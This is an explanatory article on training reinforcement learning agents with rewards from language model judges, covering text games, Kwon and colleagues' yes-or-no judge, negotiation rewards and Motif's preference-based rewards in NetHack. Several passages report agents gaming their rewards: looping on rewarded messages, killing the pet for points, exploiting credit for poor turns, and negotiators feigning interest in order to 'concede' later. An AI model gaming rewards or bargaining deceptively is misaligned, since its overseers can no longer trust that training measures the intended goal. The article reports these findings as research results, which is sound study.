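# Language model feedback as a reward signal for training reinforcement learning agents

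## Rewards, learning and language-based games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after its actions, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. In chess, the reward can be based on the rules, which define a win. A goal such as bargaining hard without being rude has no obvious formula, although most people could describe it in a sentence. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can help provide a reward for such goals. A researcher gives the model a description of the goal and an account of what the agent did, then uses the model's output as the reward or to derive one.

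Here, the judge is the language model whose feedback provides the reward signal, and a query is one call to it. The judge may give a single yes-or-no verdict on a whole run of the task, a score or label for every step, a preference between two situations, or a program that calculates the reward. The agent being trained may be a small neural network or a language model.

### The learning loop

A small text game will serve as the running example. The player starts in a room with a key on the floor, and a locked chest stands in the room to the east. The same five commands are available every turn: *take key*, *go east*, *unlock chest*, *open chest* and *look*, which only repeats the description of the room. A command that cannot work, such as unlocking a chest in another room, changes nothing but still uses a turn. The game ends after four commands, and the player wins if the chest is then open.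 Only one of the 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences wins: *take key, go east, unlock chest, open chest*. The player receives a reward of 1 on the last command of a win and 0 in all other cases.

As a reinforcement learning problem, the locked-chest game runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation (the text describing its surroundings) and picks an action (one of the five commands). The game carries out the command and returns a reward and a new observation. An episode is one complete run, from the first observation to the end of the fourth turn, and a trajectory is the record of its observations and actions. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which usually assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed so far.

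The agent needs to take earlier observations into account, because the latest one rarely contains everything it needs. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) describes a player who sees a locked blue chest. The right move depends on whether the player picked up a blue key several rooms ago, which the description of the current room may not mention. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

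Training tries to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a win in the locked-chest game is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the first command and 1 at the last. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), researchers nearly always set $\gamma$ to 1 when training language models, so an early win counts the same as a late one.

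A value function gives the expected return of a policy from a given situation. For an agent that picks its commands at random, without discounting, the value at the start is 1/625, its chance of winning. If the agent takes the key, the value rises to 1/125. If it then goes east, the value rises to 1/25, and once the chest is unlocked with one turn left, the value is 1/5. The value rises with every correct move, although the reward stays at zero until the last one. Individual actions also have values, and an action's advantage is its value minus the value of the situation. In the final situation, *open chest* has a value of 1 and an advantage of 0.8, while each of the other four commands has a value of 0 and an advantage of −0.2.

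The agent has to learn these figures from the rewards it encounters. This requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict instead of those already known to bring rewards. Text games require a lot of exploration, since a player cannot know what a box holds without opening it. Once the agent receives a reward, it must work out which earlier actions caused it, a problem called credit assignment. In the locked-chest game, the reward follows *open chest*, but *take key*, three turns earlier, was just as necessary. Côté and colleagues mention switches that have no visible effect when the player throws them but decide the game much later.

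### How a reward changes the policy

Policy-gradient methods dominate the training of language models. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the method then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The simplest version, REINFORCE, weights each action by the return that followed it. This is right on average but noisy, because every action in a lucky episode gets credit, the useless ones included. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) reduces the noise by training a second network to estimate the value function, so that it can weight each action by an estimated advantage. It also clips the updates, which keeps a single batch from moving the policy very far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network, which for a language model is often as large as the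 agent itself. Instead the agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the method compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with those of the whole group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary.

If one of eight attempts at the locked-chest game wins, its advantage is about 2.65 and that of each failed attempt is about −0.38. The basic method assigns an attempt's advantage to every word in it. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight win, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

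### The games and their own rewards

The locked-chest game is a simplified version of the games TextWorld produces. TextWorld is a software library, developed mainly at Microsoft Research, that generates text adventures. The user sets the number of rooms and objects and the length of the quest. The program then lays out a map, places the objects, makes sure the game can be won, and writes the descriptions. Keys match what they open, so a red key opens a red chest. By default, the agent gets a positive reward only when it reaches a winning state. Rewards are not much more frequent in text games generally. Côté and colleagues put the usual rate at about one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps, even for a player following the best route.

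Researchers still use TextWorld to train and test language model agents. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, includes three kinds of TextWorld quest, in which the player hunts for treasure, cooks or collects a coin. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained language models on TextWorld quests. The smallest has two rooms, three objects and a four-command solution, which makes it about the size of the locked-chest game. Their agents had to write each command without a list of valid ones, which made the task harder than the locked-chest game, but it was easier in that they had between 6 and 16 turns, depending on the experiment, to get the four commands right.

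*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses the TextWorld engine to turn household chores into text games. In a typical task, the agent must find an apple, wash it in the sink and put it in the fridge. The training set has 3,553 tasks of six types, set in simulated kitchens, bedrooms and other rooms. A command that fails produces only the message "Nothing happens". The usual measure of performance is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the whole chore.

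In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, the game marks every letter as correct, present but in the wrong place, or absent. These marks give the agent a good deal of information as part of its observation, and the researcher decides whether to also give it a reward after each guess.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the bargaining game DealOrNoDeal. Two players exchange messages to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole collection, and scores the total value of the items he or she gets. Players score nothing if they break off the talks or report different deals. They receive their scores only after the last message, and the scores do not depend on how they reached the outcome. Lewis and colleagues found that their agents sometimes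 feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could later "concede" it, a tactic that nobody had programmed.

NetHack stands out for its size. It is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must descend through more than 50 levels, fetch an amulet, climb out and offer the amulet to a god. Every game has newly generated levels, and death is permanent. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a test bed for reinforcement learning, with 93 possible actions. The observation is mostly a grid of symbols, but it includes short text messages about recent events, which a language model can read. Even expert players usually need tens of thousands of turns to win, so a reward given only for winning would almost never arrive. Küttler and colleagues recommended using the in-game score instead, since it rises with depth, kills, gold and knowledge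 of the game's items. They had reservations, because experts can win while keeping their score low.

In 2020 they also thought that machine learning would not be able to win NetHack reliably in the foreseeable future. That judgement now looks dated. Kenny (2026) reported in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a game on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. To his knowledge, it was the first win by a language model agent. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, call such wins narrow and point to lucky starting conditions and beginner-friendly characters. Their search software finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of randomly generated games. Neither result came from training an agent on rewards inside NetHack, where learning from scratch remains much slower.

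Rewards in these games are sparse because judging a half-finished game requires some knowledge of the solution, whereas a single line of code can check whether the chest is open. TextWorld has the solution to each game it generates, so it can offer an optional intermediate reward: positive when a command shortens the remaining solution, negative when it lengthens it, and zero otherwise. Most games don't come with a solution. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) reports that designers usually add rewards for subtasks by hand wherever random play is unlikely to reach the end.

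### How often a reward arrives, and how many values it can take

"Sparse" and "dense" describe how often a reward gives information, while "binary" describes how many values it can take. A sparse reward is zero at nearly every step and usually arrives only at the end of the episode; a dense reward gives information at many or all steps. A binary reward has only two possible values, whether it arrives once or at every step. The common contrast between "sparse binary" and "dense" rewards mixes these two properties.

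Researchers have rewarded Wordle agents both at the end of a game and after each guess. In *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance* (2025), the agent receives 100 if it finds the word within six guesses and 0 if it does not. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), it receives −1 for each wrong guess and 0 for the right one. Both rewards are binary, but the per-guess rewards add up to a return that can take many values. Without discounting, the first scheme gives 100 for success on either the second or the sixth guess, while the second gives totals of −1 and −5 respectively, and −6 for failure. The second scheme therefore favours speed, but separates success on the last guess from failure by only one point.

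DealOrNoDeal gives a finely graded reward, any whole number from 0 to 10, but only once, at the end. A language model is a convenient source of rewards that are both frequent and finely graded. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of getting such rewards from a language model. The most direct was to have the model write a number for what the agent had just observed.

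| | Two values | More than two values |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** (end of the episode) | Wordle: 100 for finding the word, 0 otherwise (*Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance*) | DealOrNoDeal: 0 to 10 points for the final division (Lewis and colleagues) |
| **Dense** (every step) | Wordle: −1 for a wrong guess, 0 for the right one (*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*) | NetHack: a number from a language model for each observation (Klissarov and colleagues) |

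A language model judge can give rewards that are sparse or dense, and binary or numerical. In a game where the player must open a locked chest, for example, a judge could give a dense, binary reward by answering yes or no after every command, according to whether the command brought the player closer to opening the chest. An experiment that compares a single win-or-lose reward with a numerical score at every step changes both properties at once, so it can't show which one caused a difference in learning speed. There is good reason to suspect reward frequency, because it directly affects exploration and credit assignment, but confirming this would require separate evidence.

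### From human feedback to AI feedback

Language models were trained with rewards based on opinion before they began to supply such rewards themselves. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human feedback. People compared pairs of the model's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learned to score the preferred response higher. PPO then trained the language model to produce responses with high scores. Yang and colleagues date the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to this work. Human comparisons are expensive, however, and researchers soon showed that a language model's comparisons could replace them, a practice called AI feedback. Other researchers dropped the separate reward model and had a language model score the responses directly.

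Language model feedback can also train agents that are not chatbots. The record of a text adventure is text, so a language model can compare two moments in it much as it compares two answers to a question. Klissarov and colleagues applied this idea to NetHack, Wordle, web tasks and simulated robot control, training their agents on the language model's feedback alone, without the environments' own rewards. The first experiments with a language model as the reward function used only one yes-or-no answer per episode.

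## One yes-or-no judgement for each episode

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) begins with the example of an agent that negotiates a salary for its user. A mother who needs a living wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who wants a good relationship with the company may prefer a versatile one. Training a separate reward model for every user would take a lot of labelled examples. Kwon and colleagues instead had the user describe the style once, before training, and then asked a language model whether each episode fitted it. Their judge was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that is far weaker than today's models, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Researchers still use versions of the design.

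### From a negotiation to a 0 or a 1

Each prompt to the judge has four parts. The table shows them for a round of DealOrNoDeal in which the agent, Alice, bargains with her partner, Bob, and the user wants her to be versatile.

| Part of the prompt | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Task | Two players, Alice and Bob, are dividing some books, hats and balls. |
| User's objective | In a sample negotiation, Alice first asks for a book and a hat, then for a book and a ball. The user labels this "Yes" for versatile, because her proposals differed. |
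| Episode | Alice asks for a book and a hat, Bob asks for the hat, and Alice asks for a book and a hat again. They reach a deal worth 5 points to each. |
| Question | Is Alice a versatile negotiator? |

During training, only the account of the episode changes. A short hand-written program, the parser $f$, produces it from the game's record. The judge's answer here is "No", which is correct, since Alice made the same proposal twice. Another parser, $g$, searches the answer for "Yes" or "No" and converts it to 1 or 0. On the rare occasions when it found neither word, Kwon and colleagues dropped the episode from training. The reward for a trajectory $\tau$ is therefore

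$$r = g\big(\text{LLM}(\rho_1 + \rho_2 + f(\tau) + \rho_4)\big)$$

where $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_4$ are the task, the objective and the question, and the plus signs join pieces of text.

Any reinforcement learning method can use this number. Kwon and colleagues used REINFORCE for DealOrNoDeal. Alice was a small recurrent network that had first learned to imitate human negotiators, and Bob was a similar network that stayed fixed. The two exchanged coded moves such as *propose*, *insist* and *agree*, because negotiation in free text can degenerate during training.

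The update closely followed that of Lewis and colleagues, who weighted each of the agent's actions by

$$\gamma^{T-t}(r - \mu)$$

where $T$ is the length of the dialogue, $t$ is the position of the action and $\mu$ is the running average of past rewards. They set $\gamma$ to 0.95, which gives later actions slightly more weight. Suppose that 30% of Alice's earlier negotiations earned a "Yes", so that $\mu$ is 0.3. Her repeated proposal, the last of the three moves, then has a weight of −0.3, and her opening proposal has a weight of 0.95² × −0.3, or about −0.27. Both become less likely. A "Yes" would have given them weights of 0.7 and about 0.63.

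The opening is the same as in the sample negotiation that the user approved, and only the repetition made the episode a failure. This noise averages out over many episodes, because sometimes a different second proposal will follow the same opening and the episode will get a 1.

### The Ultimatum Game

Kwon and colleagues tested the judge on three tasks. The first, the Ultimatum Game, takes a single step. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones.

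The agent played the responder. Kwon and colleagues wrote five rules for when it should reject: offers below 30% of the sum, offers below 60%, unfair offers below \$10, unfair offers below \$100, or anything except an equal split. The prompt never stated the rule outright. The researchers used the rule to measure labelling accuracy (the share of the judge's rewards that were correct) and agent accuracy (the share of cases in which the trained agent followed the rule). For comparison, they trained a small supervised network to predict the reward from the same examples the judge received.

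The judge and the supervised network did about equally well with ten labelled examples and no explanations. The judge remained accurate with a single example and a short explanation, while the network's accuracy fell. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, the judge's labelling accuracy dropped by about 32 points and agent accuracy by about 29.

This comparison favours the judge, because the network could not read explanations. In one prompt, the explanation was that a player offered \$0.22 out of \$10 should reject, since \$0.22 is less than \$3. Because \$3 is the 30% threshold, the result shows that GPT-3 could apply a rule that was nearly explicit in the prompt, which is easier than working out the rule from one example. This ability is still useful in practice, since a person can often give a reason more easily than a large set of labels.

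The task description mattered much less. Without it, labelling accuracy rose by 8% in the version that had one example with an explanation, and fell by 4.4% in the version that had ten examples without explanations.

### Matrix games

A matrix game has two players who each choose between two actions, which makes four possible outcomes. Kwon and colleagues used four well-known games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. They trained agents to pick outcomes that met one of four objectives:

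- **Total welfare:** the sum of the two payoffs is as high as possible.
- **Equality:** both players get the same payoff.
- **Rawlsian fairness:** the worse-off player gets as much as possible.
- **Pareto-optimality:** no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

Because these ideas have standard names, the prompt contained no examples. It listed the four outcomes, asked which met the objective, and supplied the opening words of a definition, so that GPT-3 had to define the objective before applying it. GPT-3 defined every objective correctly except Rawlsian fairness, which it got partly right. A baseline prompt left out the objective and asked which outcomes the players should select.

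Naming the objective raised labelling accuracy by 48 points on average. The gain shrank to 36 points when Kwon and colleagues scrambled the outcomes, assigning the familiar payoffs to different pairs of actions. In their usual version of Chicken, for example, each player gets 2 if both choose the first action, but in the scrambled version one player gets 3 and the other gets 1. Scrambling keeps the same four pairs of payoffs, so it should not affect a judge that uses only the payoffs. They suspected that GPT-3's training data included the standard games. They had also tuned the wording of the prompt on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four test games, which probably inflated the results a little.

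The trained agents were more accurate than the labels. They always chose a correct outcome for total welfare and equality, and did so 75% of the time for the other two objectives. They could outperform the labels because an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome, while the judge has to identify all of them. In Chicken, for example, the players get equal payoffs both when each receives 2 and when each receives 0. If the judge lists only the first outcome, its labels are incomplete, but an agent trained on them will still choose a correct outcome every time.

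### Four negotiating styles

DealOrNoDeal was the hardest test, because the judge had to assess a whole exchange, which could last up to 100 steps. Kwon and colleagues worried that GPT-3 would lose track of material early in a long prompt. They described each style with three sample negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation. The table shows how the agents trained on the judge's verdicts behaved. It also gives the definitions used for checking, which the judge was not given. Alice's lead is her average score in the original game minus Bob's.

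| Style | Definition used for checking | Alice's lead | Share of her moves that were unique | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Repeats the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

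The differences match the styles. In one sample negotiation, the stubborn Alice repeated the same proposal until her last move, and the talks ended without a deal. She scored zero in the original game, although she behaved just as the user had asked. The push-over Alice, given the same items and values, agreed to a deal worth 3 points to her and 10 to Bob.

On average, agents trained by the judge were 46 points more accurate than agents trained by the supervised network, and 4 points less accurate than agents trained on the true reward, which Kwon and colleagues computed from the definitions. The next table gives the rounded averages for all three tasks. The baseline is the prompt without an objective for the matrix games and the supervised network for the other two tasks.

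| Task | Labels: judge | Labels: baseline | Agent: judge | Agent: baseline | Agent: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In DealOrNoDeal, the supervised network had only three examples to learn from, and Kwon and colleagues found that it needed hundreds more to label as accurately as GPT-3. They also varied the prompt for the stubborn style. With the original prompt, GPT-3's labelling accuracy was 97%. The average fell to 93% when they changed the sample negotiations, to 91% when they replaced "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", and to 79% when they changed or removed the explanations.

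All these tests relied on definitions that the researchers had written. In a pilot study, they instead asked ten people to choose or invent a style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", without seeing any definitions. Each person picked three sample negotiations, labelled them and explained the labels. The researchers trained one agent using a prompt with these examples and another using the same prompt with the labels reversed. The participants then rated how well each agent fit the chosen style in ten new negotiations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The agent with the correct labels averaged 3.72, and the one with reversed labels averaged 1.56. But an agent trained on reversed labels is easy to beat, and the study did not compare the judge with another way of learning the same style.

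### Why accurate labels can train a poor agent

For the versatile style, the supervised network labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, but the agent trained on its labels performed much worse. The network answered "no" 96% of the time, which was often correct because about 70% of the negotiations during training were not versatile. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 70% of the time, but it would give every episode a reward of 0, so the agent could not tell which negotiations were versatile and would learn nothing. To learn, the agent needs good episodes to get higher rewards than bad ones, and a judge can label most episodes correctly without providing that difference.

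GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, showed the same pattern. It labelled 15% less accurately than GPT-3, but the accuracy of its agents was 49% lower. It labelled 24% more accurately than the supervised network but produced slightly worse agents. Anyone who picks a judge by labelling accuracy alone could therefore make a poor choice. Checking accuracy separately on good and bad episodes would have exposed the problem with the versatile labels. The effect of each kind of error is covered in the section on wrong judgements.

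Even the true reward did not produce a perfect agent. When Kwon and colleagues trained the competitive Alice on it, more of her negotiations broke down, and she failed to beat Bob in these because both players scored zero. An agent trained by a nearly perfect judge can therefore, by chance, outperform one trained on the true reward, and the shortfall of 4 points in DealOrNoDeal is only a rough measure of how much the judge's errors reduced performance.

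### What a verdict on the whole episode can judge

Some styles show only across several moves. Whether Alice's request for a book and a hat is versatile or stubborn depends on what she asked for before and what she asks for next. Whether she was competitive depends on the final scores. A judge can assess these styles from the full record, but not from a single move without its context.

Hindsight helps even when the agent receives a reward for each move, since a move that seems weak at first may later prove effective. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in SOTOPIA, a simulated social world in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. A judge rated each utterance's contribution, and a reward model learned to predict those ratings from the conversation so far. When the judge had read the whole conversation before rating, the trained agent scored 7.81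 out of 10 for achieving its goal in the hardest scenarios. When the judge had seen only the conversation up to the utterance being rated, the agent scored 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 of an agent that had only imitated GPT-4o.

A yes-or-no judgement discards much of what the judge could learn from the full record. An Alice who repeats one proposal once and an Alice who repeats it ten times both get 0 for versatility. A competitive Alice gets the same reward for winning by one point as for winning by eight. Near the start of training, when almost every episode is a failure, the reward does not distinguish the failures that came closer to success. Kwon and colleagues listed the binary reward as a limitation of their method and proposed using the probabilities that the language model assigns to its possible answers as a finer score.

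### End-of-episode rewards since 2025

Recent work on negotiation still uses a single judgement at the end, but it is usually a graded score. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a language model argued over a dilemma from opposing positions, such as protecting a patient's confidentiality and getting justice for an innocent prisoner. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, the reward depended on a score from 0 to 5, which the same model gave to a summary of the plan according to how far it advanced values such as knowledge and the well-being of others. If they had not agreed within seven turns, the reward was 0.

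During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A different judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the trained model's way of resolving the conflict to the original model's in 63% of the comparisons where it gave a consistent answer. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warned that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise. They also noted that a single score for the final plan cannot show which turns in the conversation contributed to that score.

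How much this matters depends partly on how the training method uses the score. When Yu and colleagues gave every utterance the score of the whole conversation, the resulting agent reached only 5.61 on goal achievement, more than a point below the agent that had only imitated GPT-4o, so the reinforcement learning did harm. When the judge instead estimated how much each utterance had contributed to the goal, the agent reached 7.21. In both cases, the agent learned from one utterance at a time, using a reward model that had to predict the label from the conversation so far. Such a model has little to learn from when good and bad remarks in the same conversation carry the same label.

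In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) got better results from a single reward by training on whole conversations. One model played all the characters in SOTOPIA. At the end of each conversation, GPT-5 scored each character on seven criteria, and the character's reward was the sum of those scores. Jiang and colleagues trained the model with a form of PPO that first estimates an advantage for each turn and then for the words within it. In conversations with an untrained model, their agent scored higher than Yu and colleagues' agent, which had learned from rewards for each utterance.

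This does not settle whether one reward is better than many. The two agents differed in training method as well as reward, and a GPT-5 model supplied both the reward for Jiang and colleagues' agent and the scores in the final comparison. That agent's training also easily failed without extra measures. Jiang and colleagues found that poor turns got credit whenever the conversation ended well, and that the agent learned to exploit this. They therefore had GPT-5 check each utterance for problems such as repeated instructions or mixed languages, and they set the reward to zero for any turn that failed the check. They also started from good examples and stopped training early if the problem became severe.

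The same weakness appears when the main reward doesn't come from a judge. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and the rules determine who wins. Winners got a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they were eliminated early, and losers got 0. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. But one side always wins, so players still earn rewards when everyone plays badly.

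A judge may add little where the rules or prices already define success. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a bargaining agent trained on economic results that a program can calculate. The agent, a model with 30 billion parameters, earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. The calculation works for price, but it would not measure how polite or versatile the agent was.

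By 2026, researchers often compared more detailed feedback with a single reward at the end of the episode. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) includes a baseline agent trained only on the final goal score. Liu, Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), using agents that try to persuade a simulated person. A language model played that person and ended most conversations with a decision. The agent received 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection.

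The best agent trained only on outcomes won full acceptance in 35.8% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best model without this training. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for each turn, based on how receptive the simulated person had become, the figure rose to 52.5%. The agents were rejected at similar rates and differed mainly in how many conversations never reached a decision. Liu and colleagues kept the outcome in the reward because an agent rewarded only for making someone more receptive could carry on indefinitely without asking for an answer.

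## Pairwise preferences turned into a reward at every step

A judge can read a whole negotiation before answering yes or no. A game of NetHack can last thousands of turns, too many for the prompt of a 2023 language model, and a single verdict at the end would reveal little about which turns mattered. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had the judge compare pairs of single moments instead. Their method has three phases:

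1. The judge looks at two moments from recorded games and picks the better one, and repeats this for many pairs.
2. A small network, the reward model, learns to give each moment a score that agrees with the judge's choices.
3. The agent plays the game and receives rewards based on those scores.

The judge never chooses an action and needs no information about which actions are available. Klissarov and colleagues relied on the idea that judging a result is often easier than producing it.

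### Collecting the judge's preferences

About 10% to 20% of NetHack's screens show a short text message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "It's solid stone." Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as summaries of what had just happened. They collected about 10 million observations, with no record of actions or rewards, from games played by agents at many stages of training, so the dataset covered both weak and fairly strong play. They then drew 500,000 pairs from it.

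The judge was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The prompt asked it first to describe its knowledge of NetHack and analyse the two messages, then to name the better one or answer "None". The standard prompt also told the judge to prefer players who raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.

In one pair, the first message was "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." The second was "It's solid stone", which appears when the player walks into a wall. The judge chose the first, saying that the stairs might lead deeper into the dungeon and the helmet might help in a fight. The stairs led up, so part of the reasoning was wrong, but the choice was still sensible. When the judge compared "It's solid stone" with an empty message, it answered "None".

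The judge gave a usable answer about 90% of the time. If the first reply contained no clear choice, the researchers asked again, and they dropped the pair if the second reply also contained none. They recorded "no preference" for pairs of identical messages without consulting the judge.

### From preferences to scores

The judge's answers give the better message in each pair, but not how much better it is. To turn them into scores, Klissarov and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict which item will win:

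$$P_\phi[o_1 \succ o_2] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}$$

Here $r_\phi(o)$ is the score that a network with parameters $\phi$ gives to observation $o$, and the left-hand side is the predicted probability that the judge prefers $o_1$ to $o_2$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $o_1$ scores 1 point higher, and 95% when it scores 3 points higher.

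The network learns by minimising a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the judge's actual answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,w \log p + (1-w)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers $o_1$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The weight $w$ is 1 if the judge chose $o_1$, 0 if it chose $o_2$, and ½ if it answered "no preference", so that answer counts equally for both messages.

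Suppose the network currently scores "You find a hidden door" at 2, "You kill the newt!" at 1, and "It's solid stone" at −1. The table shows the loss for each possible answer.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the judge picks the first | Loss if it picks the first | Loss if it picks the second | Loss if it has no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden door, newt | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| Hidden door, solid stone | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.55 |
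| Newt, solid stone | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |

If the judge prefers the newt to the hidden door, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. A "no preference" answer also moves the scores closer together, because its loss is lowest when they are equal, at about 0.69. If the judge always prefers the hidden door, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.31 at 1 point to 0.05 at 3 points, so the size of the gap depends partly on how long training lasts. Klissarov and colleagues stopped after ten passes through the data, around the time the loss on a held-out fifth of the pairs levelled off.

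The trained network can score any message, including ones the judge never evaluated, so the agent can train for as long as necessary without querying the judge again.

### From scores to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Klissarov and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also applied a threshold and a penalty for repetition:

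$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m) \geq \epsilon] \cdot \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

Here $m$ is the message, $\epsilon$ is the threshold, and $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a message that scores below the threshold gets no reward. They set $\epsilon$ to the median score and $\beta$ to 3.

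Suppose the three example scores are already on the new scale and the median of all messages is 0. The agent then gets no reward for "It's solid stone". For "You find a hidden door", it gets 2 the first time, 2/2³ = 0.25 the second and 2/3³ ≈ 0.07 the third. However often the agent produces this message, the total reward for it never exceeds about 2.4.

The threshold reduces noise from the judge's mistakes, but it also removes useful information. Messages about kicking the pet kitten or attacking a peaceful character had some of the lowest scores. After the threshold, they received zero reward instead of a penalty, so the reward did not discourage those actions.

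The division prevents the agent from collecting the same reward over and over. Without it, agents got stuck in endless loops. The judge favoured messages about armour and weapons, since good players use them, so the agent kept returning to these objects even though it had no commands for using them. Changing the threshold and the exponent to other reasonable values made little difference.

Counting messages is easy in NetHack but hard in environments where no two observations are exactly alike. In their 2024 comparison of reward methods, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the count with a prompt that asked the judge to compare two short sequences of observations and avoid choosing the more repetitive one. The agents did about as well as with the count, as long as the researchers kept collecting preferences during training.

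The result is an intrinsic reward, an additional reward meant to help the agent learn. The agent can train on it alone or with it added to the extrinsic reward, which the task defines. The agent receives the intrinsic reward at every step, although most steps have no message and carry little information.

### Results in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues first trained agents to get a high NetHack score. An agent that received only the intrinsic reward outscored one trained directly on the game score, and an agent that received both did better still. Random network distillation (RND), an established method that rewards the agent for unfamiliar observations, gave little benefit on this task. The messages and the counting alone could not explain the advantage, because a version that gave every message a score of 1 performed much worse.

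The agent trained on the game score rushed downwards, since new levels bring points and gold, and met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them. The agent trained on the intrinsic reward lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. With both rewards, the agent used its better fighting skills to go deeper, but it died sooner. An agent can also raise its game score by killing its own pet, because the kill earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99% of games, and the one trained on the intrinsic reward did so in 33%, with wide variation between runs.

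The game score still had some influence on the agent that never received it, because the messages came from agents trained to maximise the score and the judge's prompt mentioned it. To test the prompt's influence, Klissarov and colleagues removed the sentence of advice, which left the judge to work out the goal from its own knowledge of NetHack. The resulting agents still did well, though clearly less well than with the advice. To test the influence of the messages, they discarded all pairs with a message from a game that scored above 700. Agents trained on the combined reward lost very little, and performance collapsed only when the cut-off fell to 400, which also left much less data.

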